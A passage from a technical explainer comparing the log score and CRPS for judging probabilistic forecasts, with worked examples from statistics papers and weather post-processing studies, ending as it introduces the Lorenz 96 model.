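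RMSE depends only on the models' lines. The Laplace model's line is 0.45 too high at $x=0$, but its slope of about 0.973 partly offsets this, so its predictions are right near $x=17$ and 0.22 too low at $x=25$. The square of this error averages 0.05, and adding the noise variance of 1 gives an RMSE of $\sqrt{1.05}=1.025$. The normal model's line is right, so its RMSE is the standard deviation of the noise, which is 1, even though the model assumes the wrong shape for the noise.

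Likelihood takes both kinds of fault into account. The true distribution is known here, so the best possible average log-likelihood can be calculated, and it is −1.347 nats. The normal model falls 0.07 nats short of it and the Laplace model 0.04. The normal model's density is too low both far from the line and close to it, where the true density reaches 0.71 and the model's only 0.40. Outcomes land more than 3 away from the true line 1.4 per cent of the time, but the normal model assigns such misses a probability of only 0.27 per cent. The Laplace model assigns a probability of 1.7 per cent to misses of that size from its own line. The normal model is therefore better for making a single best guess, and the Laplace model for estimating the chance of a large miss.

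The likelihood ranking also depends on how bad each fault is. If the Laplace model's line had to start at about 0.6 instead of 0.45, the two models would tie on likelihood, and with a larger offset the normal model would lead. The normal model leads on RMSE for any offset.

### A good curve with too much uncertainty

Deshpande and colleagues' other example uses Gaussian processes, flexible models that treat an unknown curve as a draw from a joint normal distribution. A kernel function sets how strongly the curve's values at different points are correlated. The data were 100 noisy points from a sine wave. One model had a kernel for repeating curves and recovered the wave well, but Deshpande and colleagues fixed its noise variance at 1.6, when the true variance was 0.1. The other had a kernel for smooth curves that need not repeat, and the fitting procedure set its noise variance. Its fitted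 curve missed the wave and was closer to a flat line, because the model attributed most of the variation to noise.

On 10,000 test points the first model had an RMSE of 0.355 and the second 0.737, yet the second had a substantially higher likelihood. The first model scored lower because its forecasts were too spread out. Their standard deviation was at least $\sqrt{1.6}=1.26$, more than three times the model's typical error, which by a rough calculation limits its average log-likelihood to about −1.19. A normal forecast with an RMSE of 0.737 and a standard deviation equal to it would average −1.11.

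This reversal is less troubling than the one with the straight lines because it is easy to repair. With a spread that matched its errors, the first model would average about −0.38 and score better on both measures. Adjusting the parameters of the straight-line models wouldn't repair them, because maximum likelihood has already fitted those parameters.

A forecast can have a good likelihood and a badly wrong mean. Deshpande and colleagues cite a proof that two distributions can be close in KL divergence while their means are arbitrarily far apart. For example, a forecaster could take the true distribution of tomorrow's temperature and move 1 per cent of the probability to around 1,000 °C. The density at every realistic temperature would fall by 1 per cent, so the expected log-likelihood would fall by only 0.01 nats, but the mean of the forecast would rise by about 10 °C.

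Deshpande and colleagues also tested held-out likelihood as a way to choose among approximations to a Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution over a model's parameters given the data and prior beliefs. Researchers commonly use it this way because the exact posterior is often too hard to compute. In one experiment the noise grew with $x$, but the model assumed constant noise. The exact posterior's 95 per cent interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. As Deshpande and colleagues widened an approximation to this posterior, its held-out likelihood rose, because the added uncertainty about the line made up for the noise missing from the model. The approximation with the highest likelihood had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so anyone relying on it could not conclude that $x$ affects $y$. With only ten data points, some over-wide approximations scored higher than the exact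 posterior even when the model was correct. Held-out likelihood measures how close a model's predictions are to the distribution of the data, and even the exact posterior can give predictions that are far from it.

### Too wide or too narrow

Du shows that likelihood can also disagree with CRPS, another strictly proper score. Suppose the true distribution is normal with a mean of 0 °C and a spread of 1 °C. Forecasts A and B both have the right mean, but A has twice the true spread (2 °C) and B has half of it (0.5 °C).

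For a normal forecast with spread $s$ and the right mean, the expected log score is

$$\ln s+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)+\frac{1}{2s^2}.$$

For CRPS it helps to use a formula from Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, with a variance equal to the sum of theirs, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. The expected CRPS is therefore

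$$\frac{\sqrt{2(1+s^2)}-s}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

The table adds two more strictly proper scores that Du considers. The quadratic score is $\int p(x)^2dx-2p(y)$, and the spherical score is $-p(y)$ divided by the square root of the same integral. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | Log score (nats) | CRPS (°C) | Quadratic score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, spread 1 °C | 1.42 | 0.564 | −0.282 | −0.531 |
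| A, spread 2 °C | 1.74 | 0.656 | −0.216 | −0.475 |
| B, spread 0.5 °C | 2.23 | 0.610 | −0.149 | −0.475 |

All four scores rank the true distribution first. A beats B on the log and quadratic scores, loses to B on CRPS, and ties with B on the spherical score. The log score and CRPS disagree in this way for any factor, not only 2. If A is too wide by a factor $s$ and B is too narrow by the same factor, A's expected loss in CRPS is exactly $s$ times B's, but B has the larger expected loss in log score.

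CRPS and the log score rank these two forecasts differently on fewer than 2 per cent of days. B has the better log score when the temperature is within 0.86 °C of zero, which happens on about 61 per cent of days, and the better CRPS when it is within 0.89 °C, which happens on about 63 per cent. The rankings differ only when the temperature falls between those limits.

The averages disagree because the log score penalizes B much more than CRPS does when the temperature is far from 0 °C. At exactly 0 °C, B is better by 1.39 nats in log score and by 0.35 °C in CRPS. At 3 °C, B is worse by 15.5 nats but by only 0.73 °C in CRPS. At more extreme temperatures, B's deficit in log score keeps growing with the square of the temperature, while its deficit in CRPS never exceeds 0.85 °C. The CRPS deficit is limited because, for a distant outcome, the CRPS of any forecast is close to the distance between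 the outcome and the forecast's centre, minus a constant that depends on the spread.

In *Choosing a scoring rule for verification of forecast probability distributions*, Moskaitis (2010) mapped the expected log score and CRPS for normal forecasts with a range of means and variances, again with a normal truth. The two maps look alike where the forecast is too wide but differ greatly where it is too narrow. If Du's example is extended to a forecast that is ten times too wide, the expected log score is 3.2 nats and the expected CRPS is 2.38 °C. For a forecast that is ten times too narrow, the log score is 48.6 nats but the CRPS is only 0.75 °C. As the spread shrinks to zero, the log score rises without limit, while the CRPS rises no higher than 0.80 °C, the average absolute error of a single-valued forecast. Moskaitis recommends the log score when it is vital not to underestimate the variance.

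### Why proper scores can disagree

Strict propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. Two strictly proper scores therefore both rank a perfect forecast above an imperfect one, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, and all weather models are imperfect.

Each score has its own measure of distance from the truth, the expected loss from issuing the wrong forecast, which for the log score is the KL divergence. Let the true density be $q$, with cumulative distribution $G$, and let the forecast density be $p$, with cumulative distribution $F$. The expected losses are

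$$\text{log score: }\int q\,\ln\frac{q}{p}\,dx,\qquad \text{CRPS: }\int (F-G)^2\,dx,\qquad \text{quadratic score: }\int (p-q)^2\,dx.$$

All three are zero when the forecast is perfect and positive otherwise, but different kinds of error increase them by different amounts. The log score's loss depends on the ratio of the true density to the forecast density, so it becomes very large when a forecast gives almost no density to values that occur, as B does beyond 2 °C. The CRPS loss adds up the squared gaps between the cumulative probabilities, with equal weight on each degree of temperature. The gaps for A extend over twice as wide a range as the gaps for B, so A's CRPS loss is twice as large.

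Infinitely many scores are strictly proper. For forecasts over a finite set of categories, Gneiting and Raftery prove that practically any strictly convex function of the probabilities generates one. Choosing between them therefore requires a criterion other than propriety.

### Should only the observed value count?

One candidate is locality. A score is local if it depends only on the probability or density that the forecast gave to what happened. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that, for a continuous variable, the log score is effectively the only smooth score that is both local and proper.

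A short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a forecaster receives $s(p(y))$ when the outcome is $y$, with higher values better, and believes that the true density is $q$. The expected reward is $\int q(x)\,s(p(x))\,dx$. If the score is proper, this is highest at $p=q$, so moving a little probability from one value of $x$ to another cannot change it to first order. The gain per unit of probability must therefore be the same everywhere:

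$$q(x)\,s'(q(x))=a \quad\text{for every }x.$$

Hence $s'(q)=a/q$, so $s$ is $a\ln q$ plus a constant. The factor $a$ only sets the unit, such as nats or bits. A score may also include a term that depends only on the outcome, but that term is the same for every forecaster, so it cannot affect a ranking.

The result requires smoothness because the calculation uses a derivative. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* proves that the log score is unique without that condition for forecasts over categories. The uniqueness fails for yes-or-no events. A forecast that gives rain a probability of 30 per cent must give no rain 70 per cent, so every score for such a forecast is local, including the Brier score.

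Bernardo defended locality by arguing that one should judge a scientist's conclusions only by the probability they attach to a small interval around the true value. Du adds that a nonlocal score may depend largely on things that did not happen, which makes it hard to interpret, whereas a difference in log score translates directly into a ratio of probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery write that Bernardo's principle seems open to debate and note that atmospheric scientists have argued against it.

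Bröcker and Smith defend locality with more reservations. They write that it might seem unreasonable for a score to depend on anything but the value the forecast gave to the outcome, but that a forecaster may know in advance that a sensible density should be smooth. A local score gives the same value to a smooth density and a jagged one with the same height at the outcome. They conclude that the case for locality is weaker than the case for propriety. In a conference abstract the following year, they called the arguments against the log score unconvincing but still thought it worth looking for better ones.

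### Near misses

Gneiting and Raftery's main objection to local scores is that they give no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. Suppose the temperature, rounded to whole degrees, turns out to be 21 °C. Two forecasts had each given 10 per cent to 21 °C, but the first gave the remaining 90 per cent to 20 °C and the second gave it to 5 °C. Both have a log score of 2.30 nats. The first has a lower, and therefore better, CRPS (0.81 °C against 12.96 °C), and most people would also judge it far better.

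The objection is much weaker for smooth, single-peaked densities. If two normal forecasts have the same spread, the one centred closer to the outcome always gives it a higher density, so being closer does indirectly improve the log score. Gneiting and Raftery therefore consider sensitivity to distance most desirable when forecasts tend to have several peaks, as they might when a cold front could arrive before or after midday.

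Du argues the opposite, using forecasts with two peaks. In a temperature version of Du's example, one forecast spreads half its probability evenly between 8 and 12 °C and the other half evenly between 18 and 22 °C. A second forecast has the same shape but is 5 °C warmer, with peaks at 13–17 °C and 23–27 °C. The temperature turns out to be 15 °C. The cooler forecast gave this temperature zero probability, while the warmer one put half its probability within 2 °C of it. Yet the cooler forecast has the better CRPS, 2.17 °C against 2.67 °C.

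CRPS ranks the forecasts this way because they have the same shape, so the term $\tfrac12\mathbb E|X-X'|$ is the same for both and the ranking depends on the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. Every value in the lower forecast is about 5 °C away. In the higher forecast, half the probability is on average 1 °C away and half is 10 °C away, which averages 5.5 °C. More generally, the CRPS of a given forecast is lowest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gives the median no probability. Du also considers using CRPS to fit a two-peaked forecast to outcomes that always fall in the same place. If the temperature were always 15 °C and the forecaster could only slide the two peaks up or down, minimising CRPS would place 15 °C in the gap between them, while maximising likelihood would place a peak there.

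Du therefore rejects the usual claim that CRPS rewards high probabilities near the outcome. The two sides are making different comparisons. CRPS always improves when some of the probability moves closer to the outcome without crossing it, as when 90 per cent moves from 5 to 20 °C in the rounded-temperature example. It may not improve when some probability moves closer and the rest moves further away. Whether it should improve in that case depends on how the forecast is used. If costs rise in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome, 10 °C of error half the time is worse than 5 °C all the time. For a user who needs to know whether 15 °C is possible, the lower forecast was useless.

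Du calls a score implausible if one forecast can give the outcome arbitrarily many times more density than another and still get the worse score. CRPS, the quadratic score and the spherical score all fail this test, as do the wider families they belong to, but the log score passes. This argument for the log score is partly circular, because the test uses density at the outcome as the standard for judging a score on a single day, and critics of locality dispute that standard. The example of the two peaks is better evidence because it gives undecided readers something concrete to object to.

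### The unlimited penalty

The other objection is that if even one outcome occurs to which a forecast gave zero probability, its average log score becomes infinite, however good the other days were. The economist Reinhard Selten, who defended the quadratic score in 1998, objected more broadly that the log score treats small differences between small probabilities as very serious. Du quotes him as saying that it is "an unforgivable sin" under the log score to call something extremely improbable impossible.

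If one forecaster gives a flood a chance of 1 in 1,000, another gives it 1 in 1,000,000, and the flood happens, their log scores differ by 6.9 nats. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 1.000. Someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic would treat the two forecasts alike and have little use for a score that separates them sharply. But the difference matters to an insurer, because the fair premium on a policy that pays out 1 million dollars is 1,000 dollars by the first forecast and 1 dollar by the second. Du makes a similar point about forecasts of zero, which would imply free insurance.

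Defenders of the log score mostly reply that forecasters should not issue zeros. A frost is still possible when none of an ensemble's 50 members produces one, and Du cites earlier advice to replace zero probabilities with small ones that reflect the uncertainty of the forecast itself. Mixing 1 per cent of climatology into every forecast worsens the score by at most 0.01 nats on any day, and ensures that it is never more than 4.6 nats worse than climatology's. Replacing Du's forecast B with a mixture of 99 per cent B and 1 per cent A would improve the expected log score from 2.23 to 1.95 nats, while the expected CRPS would barely change, from 0.610 to 0.608 °C.

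That reply is advice to forecasters, and it doesn't help someone who has to evaluate forecasts that already contain zeros. Bröcker and Smith accept that such a person must use another score, which for a continuous variable means a nonlocal one. Gneiting and Raftery mention another remedy, which is to leave out the most extreme scores before averaging. But an overconfident forecast does worst on the days that produce those scores, so leaving them out tends to favour overconfidence.

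Gneiting and Raftery show the effect of the penalty on real forecasts. They used 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the North American Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000, from a five-member ensemble run at the University of Washington, with 16,015 matching observations. The ensemble was overconfident. The RMSE of its mean was 3.30 millibars, but the typical spread of its members was only 2.13. They turned each ensemble into a normal forecast centred on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation equal to the ensemble's own multiplied by a fixed factor. The factor that gave the best average score was 2.41 for the log score, 2.18 for the quadratic score, 1.84 for the spherical score and 1.62 for CRPS.

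Gneiting and Raftery attribute the high factor for the log score to occasions when the five members almost agreed and were wrong. Suppose the members have a standard deviation of only 0.3 millibars and their mean misses by 3. Raising the factor from 1.62 to 2.41 improves the log score for that forecast by 10 nats. If 1.62 is the right factor for an ordinary forecast, using 2.41 instead worsens its score by 0.12 nats. A single bad case can therefore outweigh about 80 ordinary ones. Gneiting and Raftery consider the log score too sensitive to extreme cases and recommend CRPS as an alternative.

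A check on the forecasts' calibration does not clearly show which score is better. The central 50 per cent intervals contained half of the observations when the ensemble spread was multiplied by 1.78, and the 90 per cent intervals contained nine-tenths of them when it was multiplied by 2.11. The factor with the best log score makes both intervals too wide, and the one with the best CRPS makes both too narrow. No single factor is right for both intervals, because a normal distribution with a rescaled ensemble spread does not have the same shape as the distribution of the real errors.

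## Temperature forecasts for weather stations, fitted by likelihood and by a rival score

Raw ensembles make poor probability forecasts for individual weather stations. A grid too coarse to resolve a mountain valley consistently gives the wrong temperature there, and ensemble members usually differ less from each other than from the observed temperature. Weather services correct both faults by statistical post-processing, which uses past forecasts and observations to turn each new ensemble into a probability distribution. Forecasters can fit the same correction by maximising likelihood or by minimising CRPS, which allows a direct comparison of the two scores on real weather.

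### A regression with a changing spread

One of the most widely used corrections comes from Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. If the ensemble has members $X_1,\dots,X_m$ with variance $S^2$, the corrected forecast is the normal distribution

$$\mathcal N\left(a+b_1X_1+\dots+b_mX_m,\; c+dS^2\right).$$

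The coefficient $a$ removes a constant bias, and the $b$s weight the members. The variance has a part $c$ that is the same every day and a part $dS^2$ that is larger when the members differ more. If the members are interchangeable, the forecast mean simplifies to $a+b\bar X$, where $\bar X$ is the ensemble mean. If $a=1.5$, $b=0.95$, $c=2$ and $d=1.5$, an ensemble with a mean of 18 °C and a variance of 1 becomes a forecast with a mean of 18.6 °C and a standard deviation of 1.87 °C. With an ensemble variance of 4, the standard deviation would be 2.83 °C.

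The fitted correction can also leave out the ensemble's spread. For a pressure forecast at Hope Airport in British Columbia on 25 May 2000, the fitted value of $d$ was zero, because the ensemble variance was barely related to the size of the errors over the training days. The five members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, but the corrected forecast gave two-thirds of its probability to the narrower interval from 1007.3 to 1011.9.

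Write $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the corrected mean and spread on training day $i$, $y_i$ for the observation, and $z_i=(y_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$ for the error measured in spreads. Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_i\left[\ln\sigma_i+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)+\tfrac12z_i^2\right],$$

while minimum CRPS estimation, which Gneiting and colleagues introduced for this purpose, minimises

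$$\sum_i\sigma_i\left[z_i\left(2\Phi(z_i)-1\right)+2\varphi(z_i)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Many meteorologists have since adopted the CRPS fit. *Convolutional autoencoders for spatially-informed ensemble post-processing* (2022) gives it as part of the standard method for temperature, and *COBASE* (2025) still uses it, refitting the coefficients to the latest 30 days.

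### Results from the Pacific Northwest

Gneiting and colleagues compared the two fits on 48-hour forecasts from the five-member University of Washington ensemble. Gneiting and Raftery used the same ensemble to look for the best fixed multiplier of the spread. Gneiting and colleagues fitted the coefficients for each forecast to the 40 most recent days with data and tested the forecasts on 39 days between late April and the end of June 2000.

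The raw five-member ensemble was far too narrow. If an observation behaves like a sixth member, it is equally likely to take any of six places in the ranking, so it should fall within the range of the five members four times in six, or 66.7 per cent of the time. Observed temperatures did so only 28.7 per cent of the time. A normal distribution with the raw ensemble's mean and variance had a log score of 21.45 nats and a CRPS of 2.07 °C, and the regression lowered these to about 2.49 nats and 1.61 °C. The table shows that the fitting method had little effect on the scores and a larger effect on the intervals that should contain 66.7 per cent of observations. Pressures are in millibars and temperatures in °C.

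| Variable | Fitted by | Log score (nats) | CRPS | RMSE | Observations inside interval | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Likelihood | 2.327 | 1.394 | 2.489 | 68.1% | 4.92 |
| Pressure | CRPS | 2.326 | 1.393 | 2.484 | 65.9% | 4.71 |
| Temperature | Likelihood | 2.490 | 1.615 | 2.917 | 72.7% | 5.92 |
| Temperature | CRPS | 2.487 | 1.606 | 2.907 | 68.6% | 5.43 |

For temperature, the likelihood fit made the intervals 9 per cent wider, and the share of observations falling inside them was 6 percentage points too high. With the CRPS fit, the share was off by only 2 points. For pressure, the two fits erred in opposite directions, by 1.4 and 0.8 points.

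Even on log score, the likelihood fit did worse on the test days, although maximum likelihood by construction gives the best possible log score on the training days. The interval widths explain this result. They imply an average spread of 3.06 °C for the likelihood fit and 2.80 °C for the CRPS fit, while the RMSE on the test days was about 2.91 °C, so the likelihood forecast was about 5 per cent too wide and the CRPS forecast nearly 4 per cent too narrow. The log score is almost flat near its optimum. For a normal forecast, a small proportional error $\delta$ in the spread worsens the score by about $\delta^2$ nats, which is 0.002 for the likelihood fit and 0.001 for the CRPS fit. The two forecasts differ by 0.003 nats, and 39 days of weather are far too few to rank them on that difference.

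The share of observations inside the intervals is more informative. If the temperature errors were normal with an RMSE of 2.91 °C, intervals of these widths would contain roughly 69 per cent of observations for the likelihood fit and 65 per cent for the CRPS fit. The actual shares were both almost 4 percentage points higher. The real errors were therefore more concentrated near zero than normal errors with the same RMSE, and some unusually large errors must have kept the RMSE at 2.91 °C.

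### How a few large errors widen the forecast

A simplified case shows what such errors do to each fit. Suppose the forecast mean is right and the spread $\sigma$ is the same every day. Setting the derivative of each sum with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives a condition that the fitted spread must meet:

$$\text{likelihood: }\frac1N\sum_i z_i^2=1,\qquad \text{CRPS: }\frac1N\sum_i e^{-z_i^2/2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.707.$$

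Fitting by likelihood sets the spread equal to the root mean square of the errors, so a large error counts by its square. When the spread is fitted by CRPS instead, each error contributes a number between 0 and 1. An error of more than about three spreads contributes almost nothing, so making it larger barely changes the fit.

In an example with 100 training days, the forecast errors on 99 days follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and on the other day the forecast misses by 12 °C. The likelihood fit gives a standard deviation of 2.32 °C, and the CRPS fit gives 2.04 °C. If the miss were 24 °C, the likelihood fit would give 3.12 °C, and the CRPS fit would still give 2.04 °C.

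Large errors may come from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, rather than from a few freak days. The logistic distribution, for example, is also bell-shaped but puts 0.86 per cent of outcomes more than three standard deviations from the centre, compared with 0.27 per cent for the normal. If the errors are logistic and the forecaster fits a normal distribution to a very long record, the likelihood fit is 7 per cent wider than the CRPS fit. The table gives the percentage of outcomes that fall inside each fit's central intervals.

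| Interval should contain | Likelihood fit contains | CRPS fit contains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 66.7% | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

The CRPS fit does better in the middle of the distribution and the likelihood fit does better in the tails. Gneiting and colleagues judged their forecasts by the 66.7 per cent interval, which favours the CRPS fit. They concluded that likelihood tends to produce needlessly wide forecasts, but if they had used a 99 per cent interval, both fits would probably have looked too narrow.

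Even without heavy tails, CRPS penalizes a spread that is too large by some factor more than one that is too small by the same factor, as the previous section showed for normal forecasts. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proved that this holds for a distribution of any shape. The log score often penalizes the smaller spread more, but this asymmetry reverses for the inverse gamma distribution and disappears for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

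### Reading a calibration histogram

Testing one interval at a time can miss faults elsewhere in the distribution. Forecasters therefore find the percentile of each forecast distribution at which the outcome fell (the 28th at Hope Airport) and plot a histogram of these percentiles, often in 20 bins. If the forecasts are calibrated, each of the 20 bins should hold about 5 per cent of outcomes, so the histogram is flat apart from sampling noise. It is U-shaped if the forecasts are too narrow and humped in the middle if they are too wide.

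When errors have heavy tails, a normal forecast produces a W-shaped histogram. In the logistic example, the two middle bins of the likelihood fit hold 11.3 per cent of outcomes instead of 10. The bins from the 5th to the 25th percentile and from the 75th to the 95th hold 36 per cent in total instead of 40, and the two end bins together hold close to the correct 10 per cent. The CRPS fit has a lower hump in the middle, but its two end bins hold too many outcomes, 11.5 per cent.

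If the errors follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 1 °C, this likelihood fit averages −2.014 nats, and a perfect forecast would average −2.000. A forecast can thus come within 0.014 nats of the best possible average log-likelihood and still have a visibly uneven histogram. This is because maximum likelihood picks the member of a fixed family of distributions with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and that member need not be calibrated.

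Wessel and colleagues built an example in which the forecast with the best likelihood is less well calibrated than one of its rivals. The outcome is normal with a spread of 1, around a centre that varies from case to case but is known to the forecaster. The first forecast mixes the true distribution with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. The shifts cancel over many cases, so its calibration histogram is flat. The second forecast is exactly right above the centre but has twice the true spread below it. Over 100,000 simulated outcomes, their log scores were 1.53 and 1.58 nats respectively, where lower is better. The best blend of the two gave the first forecast a weight of 0.72 and scored 1.52, but its histogram was no longer flat. The log score depends on both calibration and informativeness, so a gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other.

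### Replacing the normal distribution

If heavy tails cause the difference between the two fits, a heavier-tailed forecast distribution should remove it. In *Estimation methods for non-homogeneous regression models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) tested this with temperatures at 11 stations in Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland from 2011 to 2016. They used the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), at lead times from 6 to 96 hours in three-hour steps. They fitted a separate regression for each station and lead time, 311 in all, to a total of 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations.

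They divided each record at random into ten parts and forecast each part with a regression fitted to the other nine. Random splits can favour models that memorise, as the first section explained, but a regression with six or seven coefficients and about 1,700 training days can memorise little. The regressions included a seasonal cycle, and each used a normal, a logistic or a Student's t distribution. The t distribution has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom. Its tails are heavy when this parameter is low, and it approaches the normal distribution as the parameter increases.

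At an Alpine station where the ensemble was too cold, the forecasts that used a normal distribution behaved much as in the logistic example. The CRPS fit was narrower at every lead time. At some lead times, the likelihood fit's 90 per cent interval contained too many observations and the CRPS fit's contained too few, and the likelihood fit's 66 per cent interval was even less accurate. For 24-hour forecasts, the likelihood fit's histogram had a hump in the middle and the CRPS fit's had peaks at the ends. With the t distribution, the two fits were almost identical and both histograms were nearly flat.

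The t distribution also improved the scores at most stations and lead times. Compared with a normal distribution fitted in the same way, it improved the log score in 97 per cent of the likelihood regressions and 93 per cent of the CRPS regressions, and CRPS in 86 and 80 per cent respectively. The median estimate of the degrees of freedom was about 9 with likelihood and 11 with CRPS, so the tails were clearly heavier than those of a normal distribution. At the Alpine station the tails were heaviest at night and close to normal in the afternoon. For 18-hour forecasts over all stations, however, the logistic distribution was almost perfectly calibrated, while the more flexible t distribution had tails that were too heavy.

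Gebetsberger and colleagues then repeated the comparison with simulated temperatures whose true distribution was logistic. Normal regressions gave a W-shaped histogram, and more data only made the shape clearer. With logistic regressions, both fits recovered the true coefficients, and the differences between the fits shrank as the sample grew. The likelihood estimates varied slightly less from one simulated record to the next, as statistical theory predicts when the model is right. The researchers did not recommend one method over the other, but advised forecasters to choose a better distribution when the two fits disagree.

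Comparing the two fits is an easy test for a misspecified model, since it only requires fitting the same regression twice. With a few weeks of training data the two fits will differ somewhat by chance, so the test needs a long record. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement, because errors can satisfy both conditions on the spread without being normal. A histogram may still reveal a fault that the two fits share.

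Lerch (2016) reached a similar conclusion about the choice of distribution for wind speed in *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events*. The standard regression uses a normal distribution cut off at zero, whose right tail is often too light for observed winds. Log-normal distributions, extreme-value distributions, and mixtures of light- and heavy-tailed distributions improved the forecasts, particularly of high winds.

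### Neural networks

Neural networks can replace the linear equations for the mean and spread. In 2018 Rasp and Lerch trained one on 48-hour ECMWF ensemble forecasts for 537 German stations. The data covered 2007 to 2016 and included 17 variables besides temperature (Lerch, 2020). The network takes ensemble means and spreads as input and outputs the parameters of a distribution. It also learns a few numbers for each station, so a single network can adapt to local conditions at all of them. Rasp and Lerch trained it by minimising CRPS, and it outperformed the earlier post-processing methods. The network in *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024) needs no ensemble, because it learns the uncertainty of a single forecast from past errors.

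Forecasters who use more flexible equations still face the problem of choosing a distribution and a score. In *Scoring rule nets*, Roordink and Hess report that regression models trained by maximum likelihood sometimes overestimate the variance unacceptably, mostly when they predict several variables jointly. For joint predictions, no alternative to maximum likelihood is as widely accepted as CRPS is for single variables.

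Calibration is also not enough to identify the best method. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) compared several methods at 175 German stations. All of them gave calibrated forecasts, but the methods that used weather variables besides gusts were significantly more skilful, and neural networks were the best.

### Training for calibration in the tails

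A flat histogram for all days can hide poor forecasts of rare events, because those events contribute few outcomes to it. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the tails separately, using 72-hour forecasts of wind speed at 124 UK stations. They trained their models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5 per cent of the training data, as extreme.

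They call a forecast calibrated in the tail if it meets two conditions. First, the average forecast probability of exceeding the threshold must match how often the wind exceeds it. Second, when the wind exceeds the threshold, the outcomes must spread evenly over the percentiles of the part of the forecast above it. The first condition uses the forecast probabilities from all days, which avoids the bias of judging forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred.

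Wessel and colleagues trained three kinds of model on CRPS: the standard regression, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, and a generative network that outputs 250 samples. They trained each kind of network 100 times, changing only the random elements of the training. The 100 networks that output distribution parameters had nearly the same average CRPS and overall calibration, as shown by the usual histogram, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were severely miscalibrated there.

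They tried two additions to the training score. One was a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The other was a threshold-weighted CRPS,

$$\int_{t}^{\infty}\left[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\right]^2dz,$$

which counts errors in the cumulative probability only above the threshold $t$. Each addition had a weight of 5 relative to the ordinary CRPS. The table gives the change in each measure on the test data, compared with training on CRPS alone. Lower is better for all three, and the figures for the networks are averages over the 100 versions.

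| Model | Addition to CRPS | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Direct penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.77% |
| Regression | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.09% |
| Distribution network | Direct penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.12% |
| Distribution network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.11% |
| Generative network | Direct penalty | −57% | +42% | +0.98% |
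| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.15% |

The weighted CRPS roughly halved the tail miscalibration of all three models and worsened the ordinary CRPS by no more than 0.15 per cent. The direct penalty reduced tail miscalibration further for two of the models, but worsened their forecasts much more in other respects. The regression's overall miscalibration rose by 187 per cent, but from a low level, and in absolute terms its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration deteriorated. The direct penalty did little for the distribution networks on average. It helped those with badly calibrated tails and slightly harmed some whose tails were already well calibrated.

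Forecasters who train by likelihood can make a similar adjustment. In the simulated example with two forecasts, Wessel and colleagues added a version of the log score that depends on the exact outcome only when it lies above a threshold. As they gave this term more weight, the best blend moved towards the forecast that was right in the upper tail, even though that forecast had the worse ordinary log score.

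## The Lorenz 96 model: better likelihood, unstable simulation

Unlike the corrected temperature forecasts in the previous section, a parameterization's output feeds back into the weather model, so its errors can compound. Parthipan and colleagues compared three parameterizations of a small simulated atmosphere, both by held-out likelihood and by running simulations freely with each one. Under conditions unlike those in the training data, the parameterization with the best likelihood was the only one whose simulations diverged to infinity.

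### An atmosphere of 264 numbers

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described the system, known as Lorenz 96, in 1996. It has eight slow variables, $X_1,\dots,X_8$, at points around a circle of latitude. Each is coupled to 32 fast variables, so there are 256 of these, $Y_1,\dots,Y_{256}$. The variables have no units. They evolve by

$$\frac{dX_k}{dt}=F-X_k+X_{k-1}(X_{k+1}-X_{k-2})-\sum_{j=32k-31}^{32k}Y_j,$$

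$$\frac{dY_j}{dt}=100\,Y_{j+1}(Y_{j-1}-Y_{j+2})-10\,Y_j+X_{k(j)},$$

where $k(j)$ is the slow variable to which $Y_j$ belongs. In the first equation, the product term stands for the transport of air around the circle, $-X_k$ is friction, the constant $F$ is an outside forcing that keeps the system moving, and the sum is the combined effect of the fast variables. With the usual coefficients, shown here, the fast variables change ten times as quickly as the slow ones and are about a tenth of their size. (Parthipan and colleagues print a minus sign before the last term of the second equation. The plus sign here comes from Gagne, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning for Stochastic Parameterization*, whose configuration they used. With the plus sign, the coupling passes energy between slow and fast variables without creating any.)

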